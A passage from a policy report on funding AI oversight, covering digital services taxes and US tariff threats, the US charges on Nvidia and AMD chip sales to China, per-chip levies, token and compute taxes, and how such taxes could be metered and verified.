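The oil levy was able to start without the United States once negotiators relaxed its entry conditions. Pillar One could not do the same, because without American companies it would have had few profits left to share. A treaty on an AI levy would face much the same problem.

### Tariffs and repeals

US administrations of both parties have argued that digital services taxes discriminate against American companies. The thresholds are so high that few companies from other countries have to pay. US trade officials found that Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta would pay about 75% of the part of the French tax that falls on advertising. In 2020 the United States announced 25% tariffs on some French goods in response to the tax, but it repeatedly delayed them and then dropped them in 2021 while the Pillar One talks continued.

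Canada's parliament passed a 3% digital services tax in June 2024, covering revenue from January 2022 onward. Google began adding 2.5% to bills for adverts shown in Canada that October, according to a notice quoted in Freezenet's *Google Says It Will Be Passing Digital Services Tax onto Users*. On 27 June 2025, three days before the first payments were due, Trump broke off trade talks over the tax. Canada gave in two days later, announcing that it would repeal the tax, and the talks resumed. Canada sent about three-quarters of its exports to the United States, so it had far more to lose in a trade dispute than the tax could raise.

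India also abolished its two charges on digital companies, one in 2024 and the other in 2025. Other governments have promised in trade agreements with the United States not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies.

On 26 June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposed a digital services tax on American companies. He said the tariff would override existing trade deals, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). The threat was aimed mainly at European countries that were considering new taxes. That April, the German parliament had debated a Greens proposal for a 10% tax, according to Parsons's *Germany's Digital Tax Debate* (2026).

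Trump may find it hard to carry out such a threat as quickly as he promised. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs he had imposed under an emergency law. He can still use Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against unfair foreign practices, but only after an investigation. In July he announced such an investigation into the EU over its fines on American technology companies, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*.

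Britain and France have kept their taxes through years of such threats. In October 2025 the finance committee of the French National Assembly approved an amendment to raise the rate from 3% to 15% (Cazeneuve, Cazenave and colleagues, *Amendement n° I-CF1827*, 2025), although the rate stayed at 3%. American pressure does not always work, but a government considering an AI levy has to expect it.

The complaint about discrimination would be hard to avoid with an AI levy, because the five leading developers are all American. Charging domestic companies on the same terms would help, and so would a lower threshold that also covered Chinese and European developers. But the American companies would still pay most of the levy.

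### The UN tax talks

With Pillar One stalled, many developing countries want the United Nations to write the rules instead. Members are negotiating a framework convention on international tax and two additional agreements, one of which covers services sold across borders. In September 2026, Eurodad's *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026) put the formal deadline about a year away. African governments have proposed that a country should be able to tax a company if customers pay it from that country or if it engages with the market there, even if it has no office there.

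Kenya's 1.5% digital services tax raised only $5 million in 2024. That tax and the 3% levy that replaced it in December 2024 together raised only $12 million in one fiscal year. Human Rights Watch argues that one country can do little alone, because it struggles to make foreign companies pay and is exposed to American retaliation.

Negotiators began going through the draft line by line in New York in August 2026 but did not settle which countries could tax what, according to Africa Confidential's *African negotiators claim ground in global tax battle* (2026). Another round began in Nairobi on 30 November and is due to end on 10 December. The revised text for that meeting still left several main questions open, according to the Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*.

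The United States has left the talks, which limits what the convention could do about American AI companies. A country that has a tax treaty with the United States would still have to follow the treaty's limits on taxing companies without a local office, unless it ended or renegotiated the treaty. Even where the new rules applied, the money would go to national treasuries, and governments would need a separate agreement to send any of it to an AI oversight body.

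## The US government's charge on AI chips sold to China

The United States objects when other countries tax its technology companies, but in August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China. The government later turned to a 25% tariff on more powerful chips. These charges are the nearest a government has come to a levy on AI chips, though the money goes to the Treasury and not to any overseer of AI. They have probably raised little so far, because few of the chips have reached China.

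### A deal with no law behind it

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips because they could help China build better AI and weapons. Nvidia and AMD responded by designing weaker chips for the Chinese market, the H20 and the MI308. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped them from selling these too, and in August it let sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue. AMD could have earned up to $5 billion a year from full access to the market, according to Digital Watch's *Nvidia and AMD to pay 15% share of China AI chip revenue*. At that level, it would have paid the government $750 million a year.

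Nvidia never paid the charge. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, told congressional investigators in December 2026 that the company had shipped few H20s and had refused to pay because "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing" (Gooding, 2026, *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*). He argued that the Export Control Reform Act doesn't let the government charge for considering an export licence and that the Constitution forbids export taxes.

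The constitutional rule reads "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Southern states wanted it in 1787 because they depended on exporting crops and feared that Congress would tax those exports. The Supreme Court has applied the rule strictly. In 1998 it ruled unanimously that exporters did not have to pay a harbour charge of 0.125% of the value of their cargo. The government can charge exporters for a service, but the fee has to roughly match their use of it, and the value of a cargo is a poor measure of how much dredging a ship needs. A 15% share of revenue would be much harder to defend than the harbour charge was.

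Chips that go straight from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in China arguably aren't "exported from any State", but the ban on licence fees would still apply to them.

### Bringing the chips through America

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers in exchange for 25% of the sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers that Trump had first asked for 50% and that he himself had suggested 15%, according to *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026). So the rate came from bargaining rather than from an estimate of what the sales would cost the public.

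After hearing Teter's testimony, Representative Gregory Meeks said that administration officials had devised a tariff because Teter had warned that direct payments had no legal basis, according to *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales* (The Intellectualist, 2026).

The tariff depends on two measures from January 2026. The Commerce Department required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips before Nvidia could export them to China, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). The same week, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips not intended for use in the United States. Chips for American data centres are exempt, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Additional tariff imposed on imports of some semiconductors*.

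An H200 made in Taiwan must therefore be shipped to the United States for testing, and the importer pays the tariff on arrival. If the chip is valued at $25,000, the tariff is $6,250. Nvidia can then export it to China under its licence. Importers can usually reclaim most of the duty on goods they re-export, which would have left the government with almost nothing. The order rules out these refunds, according to EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026).

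The Constitution allows taxes on imports, and Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president adjust them for national security. The Supreme Court's February 2026 decision against Trump's emergency tariffs concerned a different law. But a court could still decide that the chip duty is in effect an export tax, because it applies only to chips that leave the country. The government could answer that the duty is owed on arrival, before any export begins.

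No court appears to have ruled on whether the charge is legal. Nvidia and AMD are best placed to sue, but they need the government's permission to sell. BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026) quotes Huang describing the 25% as a "licensing fee for inspecting the technology". That description wouldn't help the government, because the law bars licence fees and testing a chip surely costs much less than $6,250.

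### Many licences, few sales

Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked for permission to send 3.4 million AI chips to China. The Commerce Department approved 879,000, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Nearly 580,000 of the approved chips were H200s. At $25,000 each, these would sell for $14.5 billion, and a 25% charge would raise about $3.6 billion.

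Hardly any of these sales have happened. A Commerce Department official said in February 2026 that Nvidia had not yet sold a single H200 to China, and another told Congress in July that "very few" had been shipped. China at first blocked imports. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent receive their first H200s under import licences that it grants case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

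That month Nvidia reported that H200 sales to China had made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the previous quarter, and wrote off $400 million of unsold stock. Its total revenue for the quarter was $96.2 billion, so the H200 sales must have been below $962 million, and a 25% charge on them would have raised less than about $240 million. There appears to be no published figure for what the government has collected. Nvidia's forecast for the following winter assumed no revenue from AI processors for Chinese data centres, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

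An oversight body could not rely on income from a charge like this, because either the US or the Chinese government can cut it off, and the charge gives Chinese buyers another reason to choose local chips.

### Paying for permission

Many members of both parties in Congress objected to the sales themselves. Export controls are supposed to stop dangerous transactions, and a payment doesn't make a transaction less dangerous. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, responded to the 15% deal by saying, "Chip export controls aren't bargaining chips." Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House hearing that H200 sales would "supercharge" China's military modernization (The Star, *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China*, 2026). Critics also worried that American diplomats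 would find it harder to persuade allies to restrict their own exports. A week after the hearing, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill to tighten the controls (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026).

The administration answered that the sales would help the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had argued in 2025 that selling China chips that were not the most advanced would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Nvidia's best chips remained banned. China could import at most half as many of the approved chips as American customers bought, and buyers could not use them for military purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*.

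The ban on military use is hard to enforce. Teter said that Nvidia had not checked H200s after they arrived in China. According to Bardella (2026) in *THE AGENDA*, a company with links to the Chinese defence industry had appeared on the list of approved recipients, and Teter believed that Nvidia blocked it only after press reports. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD all received approvals even though the Pentagon lists them as linked to the Chinese military.

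It is less clear that the money influenced the government's decisions. The Commerce Department approved only about a quarter of the chips companies had asked to sell, and in November 2026 it tightened the rules, which might cost the Treasury some revenue. But Teter said the stated reason for the H200 charge was to bring the Treasury more money, and a government that earns $6,250 from each approval has a reason to approve more. An AI levy could avoid this incentive by applying to every advanced chip, whether or not its sale needed permission.

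### Charging every chip

Few companies would have to pay. Epoch AI tracks six chip designers, and TSMC is the dominant manufacturer. TSMC also does much of the packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, and ASE and Amkor do most of the rest. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the special memory that AI chips need.

Nvidia alone could fund an oversight body. It sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products, which include networking equipment as well as chips, in the three months to 25 October 2026, according to NVIDIA. Four quarters at that pace would come to $430 billion:

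| Rate | Yearly income from Nvidia's data-centre sales | Charge on a $25,000 chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $43 million | $2.50 |
| 0.023% | $100 million | About $6 |
| 0.1% | $430 million | $25 |
| 1% | $4.3 billion | $250 |

A 0.1% levy would raise almost as much as the top of Curl's range for a body that enforces standards, and a 1% levy would raise more than eight times that maximum. Extending the levy to other chip designers would raise more. A levy of about $6 a chip would fund the $100 million body from the earlier examples, which is roughly a thousandth of the American tariff and too little for buyers to notice.

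The levy could be collected at three points:

- **The factory.** Taiwan could charge TSMC for each advanced chip it makes. This would cover chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, since both still rely on outside manufacturers. A percentage charge would need a higher rate here, because Nvidia's production costs are only about a quarter of its sales and TSMC receives only part of that.
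- **The designer.** The United States could charge Nvidia, AMD and the other American designers, whose accounts it already audits for tax. But the Constitution would prevent it from taking a percentage of the price of chips exported from American soil. A fee on those chips would have to reflect the cost of a service, such as tracking them.
- **The border.** Each country could charge chips on import. American customs officers already do this for the tariff, and they have to establish where each chip will be used. A levy without exemptions would be simpler, because the destination wouldn't matter.

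Huang's testimony suggests that a levy on the whole industry might meet less resistance than the China deal. He said Nvidia would comply with a charge that the government enacted through proper procedures and applied to every company instead of a single chip or firm. But he was talking about the US government and might feel differently about paying an international body.

### Smuggling

The 25% tariff adds a reason to smuggle AI chips into China, but the main one is that many of the chips are banned there altogether. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000.

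Some of the known cases are large. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million that may have contained Nvidia chips. Prosecutors accused the men of lying to suppliers about who would use the servers. In October 2025 a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty to smuggling. American prosecutors said he and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips with false shipping papers.

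Singapore has also investigated Megaspeed, a local cloud company that bought Nvidia chips. Teter said Nvidia did not check all the chips it had sold to Megaspeed and eventually stopped selling to the company. The chairmen of two House committees said his testimony raised "real questions" about whether Nvidia had kept basic systems for complying with export controls, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026).

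Smuggling would be a much smaller problem for a general levy. Smugglers usually get their chips from someone who bought them openly, so a levy collected from the factory or the designer would already have been paid. A levy of $6 per chip would also give people little reason to risk prison to avoid it. Even if all 140,000 chips in the central estimate had escaped the levy, an oversight body would have lost only $840,000.

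Chinese companies can also avoid the American tariff without smuggling by renting chips in another country's data centres, because no chip is then sent to China. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to block such remote access, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). A general levy would cover those chips when the data centre bought them.

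### Chips that would escape

Chinese-made chips would remain a gap in the levy unless China joined. Huawei designs AI chips and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes them, so neither Taiwan nor the United States could collect a levy on them. In December 2025 the gap looked fairly small. The House's Select Committee on the CCP (2025) argued in a letter to Lutnick that Chinese factories could not yet make the most advanced chips in large numbers, and cited a report that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's output. By August 2026 domestic chips dominated the Chinese market, partly because China let in few foreign ones. A levy of $6 a chip would not give Huawei a noticeable advantage over Nvidia, but China's developers would contribute little to the cost of overseeing AI.

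A levy on new chips would also miss those installed before it began, but if computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, those older chips would make up only 30% of it after one year and 9% after two.

A more serious weakness is that developers would pay only when they buy chips. A developer that bought 500,000 chips in 2027 would pay about $3 million that year and could train models on them until 2031 without paying again. If chip sales collapsed, an apportioned levy would protect the body's income, but the companies still buying chips would pay for the oversight of those that had stocked up earlier.

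An annual charge on installed chips would fix this, but the collector would have to know who had them. Teter replied "Every one? No." when asked whether Nvidia knew the location of every export-controlled GPU it had sold. He said he would welcome a tracking system. Until there is one, an annual charge could start with the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute, because their data centres are too big to hide.

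## Token taxes and the metering of cloud computing

A levy on the use of AI models, or on the computing time behind them, would keep bringing in money after developers had bought their chips. American politicians and company leaders have proposed several such taxes since 2025, mostly to help workers who lose their jobs to AI. None has become law, and none would pay for overseeing AI. But their sponsors have had to decide exactly what to tax, as the designers of an oversight levy would.

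### From a podcast idea to bills in Congress

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that the government could take 3% of the revenue from each use of a model and redistribute it. He called this a "reasonable solution to the problem" although it was against his financial interest, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

In April 2026, Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposed a higher rate of 10% on the price of AI tokens in *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*. He said this surcharge would roughly match what employers pay in payroll taxes. The money would go into a fund that Congress could spend only on displaced workers, and lawmakers would decide later how to help them.

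Others want to charge a fixed amount per token. The investor Mark Cuban has called for a token tax, according to The AI Daily Brief. Tom Steyer, while running for governor of California, proposed charging large corporate users a fraction of a cent. Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, suggested a similar charge on companies to fund apprenticeships.

A tax of a fraction of a cent per token could be far more than the price of the service. Suppose a developer charges $10 for a million tokens, or a thousandth of a cent each. A tax of a tenth of a cent per token would add $1,000 to that $10 bill. To match Amodei's 3%, the tax would be 0.00003 cents per token.

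On 6 August 2026, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the most detailed bill. A large AI company would owe the greater of 2% of the market value of the tokens its models process or 3% of its revenue from AI services, according to PRIA's online summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. The revenue would include certain sales to related companies. Some research and nonprofit uses would be exempt.

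Casar told an interviewer that taxing the higher amount would stop companies from "gaming the system by rapidly changing the definition of a token", as quoted by TaxProf Blog. Taxing the higher amount could also extend the tax to free services. A company with $10 billion in AI revenue would owe $300 million under the revenue calculation. If all the tokens it processed, including those for free users, would have sold for $18 billion, it would owe $360 million under the token calculation. But *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) refers to the tokens that companies "sell", so it is unclear whether free use would count.

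The rates would rise with unemployment. All the money would go to a trust fund for a new agency, the Work Protection Administration, which would pay for jobs in areas such as housing, child care and infrastructure. Tying the rates to unemployment makes sense for a jobs programme, but an AI inspectorate's costs don't depend on the unemployment rate.

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced a broader bill that September. It would tax digital advertising, the "excess profits" of AI companies and the use of AI, measured by the data it generates. The money would go to an "AI Horizon Fund", which would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and repay it over time. The fund would support job training, small businesses and higher unemployment benefits, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026).

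The tax scholar Andrew Leahey pointed out that Kelly's bill oddly defines a unit of "computational processing" as 10 kilobytes of data (Leahey, 2026). Ten kilobytes is roughly 2,500 tokens of English text. A 10-megabyte video would count as 1,000 units, while a one-page proof that took a model hours of computing would fit within a single unit.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants AI companies to pay a one-time 50% tax in shares, which would give the government ownership instead of a yearly income.

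Neither Casar's nor Kelly's bill appears to have come to a vote. The House sent Casar's to two committees, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), and Kelly's had no co-sponsors when he introduced it. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Tax Foundation's *Should We Tax Artificial Intelligence?* notes that Democrats won control of both chambers in November. They could reintroduce either bill, but President Trump could veto it.

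The idea has some support outside the Democratic Party. Ramzanali cites a poll in which 64% of voters in battleground states favoured new taxes on AI and big technology companies. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, called the push for a tax "not bad", though his colleague Mike Rounds warned that a tax would drive AI development abroad (Roll Call, *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes*, 2026).

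### Checking the number of tokens

AI companies already count tokens to bill their largest customers, as Casar argued in The American Prospect. But a tax authority would need to check those counts. Irwin and colleagues would give the job to the cloud providers that run developers' models:

1. The developer charges a customer for tokens, and the cloud provider records the amount. The tax is a percentage of the bill, so a 10% tax on $1 of tokens is 10 cents.
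2. The provider checks the developer's token count against its own logs, without looking inside the model.
3. If that check fails, the provider uses a "norm" based on the average number of tokens for that type of model and language.
4. If the norm doesn't work either, outside auditors examine how the model produced its answers. The developer has to give them access.
5. The provider reports the tax due to the government. The money goes to the country where the customer used the model, wherever the data centre is.

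Suppose a developer reports selling 8 billion tokens at $10 per million, across 10 million answers that average 800 tokens each. It would owe $8,000 on sales of $80,000. If the provider could not confirm the count and the norm was 1,000 tokens per answer, the developer would owe $10,000 instead.

A developer could cheat in several ways. It could split the same text into fewer tokens for the tax authority than for the customer, or bill for an expensive model but run a cheaper one. Many models also produce hidden "reasoning" tokens before they answer, which an outside auditor can't count.

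Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet found reliable ways to do the outside checks or set the norms, so for now their design would depend on audits inside developers' systems. They see these audits as a last resort because developers want to protect trade secrets. They suggest research into hidden marks in model output and secure chip hardware that could confirm the count.

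A percentage tax may not need such elaborate checks. Tax authorities already audit companies' sales for VAT, and could check how much money a developer received without counting tokens. The token count matters more when customers pay a flat subscription or nothing.

Cloud providers aren't fully independent checkers either. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. Google also develops its own models, so it would be checking itself. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same requirements to a company that is both a developer and a cloud provider, but a government would probably want someone else to audit that company's records.

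The design would exempt small AI companies and sales to other businesses. Exempting business sales would prevent the tax from being charged repeatedly along a supply chain, but it would also shrink the tax base. If a developer made 80% of its sales to businesses, a 10% tax would raise only 2% of its revenue. Steyer and McMorrow, by contrast, wanted to charge corporate users.

### Four measures of computing

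A compute tax would avoid counting tokens and could cover training as well as everyday use. It could be based on chip-hours, the number of operations the chips perform, electricity or the customer's cloud bill:

| Base | What already records it | Who has the record | How a company could reduce its bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | Cloud billing systems | Cloud provider | Use fewer, faster chips, or its own |
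| Operations | Training logs, counters on chips | Developer or chip owner | Report too few operations |
| Electricity | Utility meters | Utility and data-centre owner | Generate power on site |
| Cloud bill | Invoices | Cloud provider and customer | Use its own chips, or shift charges to untaxed services |

Chip-hours are the easiest of these to start with. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware and found that cloud providers' billing records were ready to use. They already show the type of chips, how long a customer used them, how the chips were connected and how much power they drew. But each provider sees only its own customers, so no single provider would notice if a developer split its work among three clouds to stay below a threshold.

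The number of operations is closer to what an AI inspector wants to know. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but regulators rely on developers' own figures. Ansari found that neither the EU, the United States nor the United Kingdom had set up an independent technical way to check them.

Electricity meters are accurate but can't separate AI from other computing. Senator Mark Warner faced this problem when he proposed ending a tax break for AI data centres. According to the Tax Foundation, his bill defines an AI data centre as one that uses at least 20% of its capacity for AI. A data centre at 19% would therefore keep the tax break, while doing nearly the same work as one at 20% that would lose it.

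Software can often identify AI work from patterns in power use, network traffic and chip activity. In tests described by Ansari, it recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But nobody has systematically tested it against companies trying to disguise their AI work. A tax on AI but not on other computing would give companies more reason to do this.

### Chicago's cloud bills and Virginia's meters

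Chicago has taxed cloud computing for years. The city treats paying to use a provider's computers as renting equipment, and the provider adds the tax to the customer's bill. The rate rose from 9% to 11% in 2025 and to 15% in 2026. Small new businesses are exempt.

The city expected the 2025 increase to raise about $128 million a year, or $64 million for each percentage point. On that basis, a 15% tax would raise about $960 million if customers didn't cut their spending. That total includes revenue from other rentals, such as cars, and the money goes to the city's general budget.

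Chicago taxes cloud services used in the city even if the servers are elsewhere. A company can't avoid the tax by moving its work from a data centre in Illinois to one in Iowa, but a developer whose engineers all work in San Francisco would owe Chicago nothing. Because the tax covers ordinary business software too, the city doesn't need to define AI.

The breadth of a tax on all cloud services may help it survive politically. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts laws for American states, has published *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act*, which opposes taxes that single out AI or the computing power behind it. A tax on all cloud services would not single out either.

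Lawmakers in Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, approved a tax on the centres' electricity use in 2026. Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, has proposed a national version. It would charge one cent per kilowatt-hour at data centres with more than 1 megawatt of power capacity, and the revenue could pay for housing, public lands and infrastructure, according to Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*.

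Salinas expects her tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies that it would apply to 176 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity at one cent each. American data centres used about that much in 2023, so the tax would probably raise more now. Virginia's data centres used about 34 billion kilowatt-hours that year, roughly a quarter of the state's electricity, and would have owed about $340 million at Salinas's rate.

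### One training run, different bills

Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 60 days. That is 28.8 million chip-hours, which would cost $57.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the run needs about 40 million kilowatt-hours of electricity.

Two competitors do the same training on newer chips that are three times as fast. These chips use 2 kilowatts each and rent for $4.50 an hour. One competitor rents them and the other owns them. The table compares a 1% tax on cloud bills with Salinas's tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour:

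| Developer | Chip-hours | Cloud bill | 1% of the cloud bill | Electricity tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rents older chips | 28.8 million | $57.6 million | $576,000 | $403,200 |
| Rents newer chips | 9.6 million | $43.2 million | $432,000 | $192,000 |
| Owns newer chips | 9.6 million | None | Nothing | $192,000 |

The three developers produce equally capable models but owe different amounts because of the chips they use and who owns them. At Chicago's 15% rate, the developer renting older chips would owe $8.64 million on its cloud bill, and the one that owns its chips would still owe nothing.

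A charge on operations would treat the developers equally. If an H100 performs 400 trillion operations a second during training, each developer needs about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, four times the EU's threshold. At $1 for every 10<sup>20</sup> operations, each would owe about $415,000.

A government could get close to this result by adjusting chip-hours for the speed of the chip. If an hour on a newer chip counted as three hours on an H100, all three developers would have used 28.8 million adjusted hours. The tax authority would need only billing records and a published list of chip speeds. Companies would argue over the list, though, because a chip can be much faster at some tasks than at others.

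An electricity tax rewards efficient chips, which may suit a state worried about its power grid. But an oversight body using one would charge less for the same model just because the developer could afford better hardware.

### Computing without an invoice

To levy a percentage tax on computing that a company does in its own data centres, a government would have to estimate a price, such as what a cloud provider charges for similar chips. Casar's bill does something similar for tokens by using their market value.

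The price would be open to dispute. If a developer used 10 million chip-hours in its own data centre, a 1% tax would cost it $200,000 at a market price of $2 an hour. The developer might argue that large customers get discounts and that its true cost was $1.20, which would reduce the tax to $120,000.

Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, has proposed a "low single-digit" tax on the revenue of data-centre operators. According to the Senate Finance Committee white paper (2026), the tax would come with rules to prevent avoidance. These rules would need to cover a company such as Meta, which uses its data centres mainly for its own products and earns most of its money from advertising.

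Companies that run open-weight models on their own computers are harder to find. Under Casar's bill, such a company would pay the tax if it used the model to reduce its workforce costs. But it could say it was using AI to improve its service, and its tax bill might then depend on whether officials believed it. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international registry of advanced chips, which would help officials find large installations.

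A tax on data-centre electricity would also cover the use of open-weight models, but it would miss the smallest sites. Salinas's threshold is 1 megawatt, enough to power about 700 H100s in the earlier example. A company could run a model for a large workforce on fewer chips than that and owe no tax.

This matters less for an oversight levy than for a tax meant to replace lost payroll taxes. An inspectorate needs a fixed and fairly small sum, which it can raise from the companies that train the leading models without charging every office that downloads one.

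### Bundles, tokens and efficiency

Many customers buy AI bundled with other products. In January 2025 Microsoft added its Copilot AI assistant to its personal Office subscription in the United States and raised the monthly price from $6.99 to $9.99. The $3 increase is one estimate of what the AI was worth, but later subscribers see only a single price.

A tax on AI revenue would encourage companies to set prices in misleading ways. If a company sells software for $20 a month and an AI assistant for another $10, a 3% tax on the assistant would be 30 cents. The company could cut the tax to 3 cents by charging $29 for the software and $1 for the assistant, and the customer would still pay $30. Taxing the computing avoids this problem, because the assistant uses the same chips however the company splits the price.

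Developers can change the size of tokens as easily as they can change prices. If a developer redesigned its system so that each token covered twice as much text, it could double the price per token and charge customers the same amount for the same text. A fixed tax per token would then raise half as much, while a percentage tax would raise the same amount. Irwin and colleagues aren't very worried about developers using fewer tokens, because they think this would save energy. But a developer could also choose larger tokens mainly to cut its tax.

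The Tax Foundation compares token and compute taxes with the "bit tax" that some economists proposed in the 1990s on data sent over the internet. In 1999 the United Nations Development Programme suggested charging one cent for every 100 emails of 10 kilobytes each to help connect poor countries, but the tax never took effect. A bit tax would have charged as much for a holiday video as for valuable business data of the same size, and Kelly's 10-kilobyte unit would repeat that problem.

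Better software can shrink the base of a compute tax. Irwin and colleagues give the example of a developer that halves the operations its model needs to write 1,000 tokens of website code. The tax owed would fall by half if it were charged on operations, even though the customer receives the same output, but would not change if it were a fixed amount per token. They prefer to tax tokens partly for this reason, but are open to combining the two taxes.

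An apportioned levy would protect an oversight body's income from this, though a developer that improved its software faster than its competitors would pay a smaller share.

### Keeping customers' work private

A tax authority can collect a compute levy without reading anyone's chatbot conversations. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning as the total approaches a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Verifying token counts is more intrusive because the provider may need to examine the text.

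Even totals can be sensitive, because a sudden increase in chip-hours could reveal to a competitor that a developer had started training a new model. An oversight body could limit this risk by collecting figures every quarter and publishing only the industry total and the rate. Each developer could then check its own bill, but not whether its competitors had reported honestly.

That could lead to lawsuits like those over the EU's platform fee, where some companies kept their user counts confidential. An independent auditor could check every company's figures and certify the total. The auditor would need access to cloud records in several countries, and some governments might refuse to let those records leave the country.

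### Meters on the chip

Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters that record its operations, memory use, data transfers and power consumption. Engineers use them to find faults and improve performance. Someone who controls the chip's firmware, its built-in software, may be able to alter the readings, so the counters are not secure meters. Ansari suggests using them for domestic regulation where cloud providers are willing to cooperate.

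No one has yet built even a working prototype of a chip-based meter that an owner could not secretly alter. One proposal would put 10,000 small security circuits on each chip. Each circuit would track how much computing the owner was still allowed to do and block further work when the allowance ran out. Together, the circuits would use less than 1% of an H100's transistors, but they would be spread across the chip, where someone with the right equipment could tamper with them.

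Another design would put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip to monitor everything that goes in and out. This design would be easier to protect, but it could slow the chip down, and nobody has published tests showing by how much. A fault in the processor could also disable the whole system.

Researchers cited by Ansari estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and another four years to get them into enough data centres. If work started now, the meters would be in wide use by about 2032 at the earliest. The levy would also need a way to charge for older chips without meters.

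An oversight levy could start without them. In the earlier example, a $100 million budget cost chip owners $8.33 a year for each H100 equivalent, or about a tenth of a cent per hour of continuous use. A company that hid 100,000 chips would save only $833,000 a year, so billing records, spot checks and fines might be enough to deter cheating. But if inspectors used the same records to decide which models to examine, a developer could have a much stronger reason to hide a training run than avoiding the levy.

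## The dispute over a compute tax: raising money or reducing risk

In 2026 American economists and politicians argued over a compute tax, a charge on the processing power behind AI. Some supporters want to raise money, and others want companies to adopt AI more slowly. An oversight levy is meant only to raise money, so several of the main arguments for and against a compute tax barely apply to it.

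The idea reached a wide audience in May through an article in the Wall Street Journal. Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, told the paper that the biggest AI companies pay too little tax and that the revenue from an AI tax should go directly to ordinary people, according to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026). Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate at MIT, instead called taxing computing a "sensible policy lever" for slowing automation, as quoted by the Cato Institute (2026). Representative Casar wrote in The American Prospect that his AI tax should both slow job losses and pay for a jobs programme.

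Faivre and Cen distinguish three aims that call for different taxes: correcting harm, redistributing AI's gains and costs, and paying for oversight. The rate of a tax meant to correct harm should match the damage that one more unit of the taxed activity does to other people. A tax meant to redistribute should fall where the gains are, such as on unusually high profits. A tax meant to pay for oversight only has to cover the overseer's costs, and Faivre and Cen would set the rate no higher than that requires.

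### How a corrective tax works

The English economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that companies do too much of an activity when other people bear part of its cost. A factory owner, for example, has little reason to care about smoke that blows over someone else's house. A corrective tax makes the owner pay for the damage.

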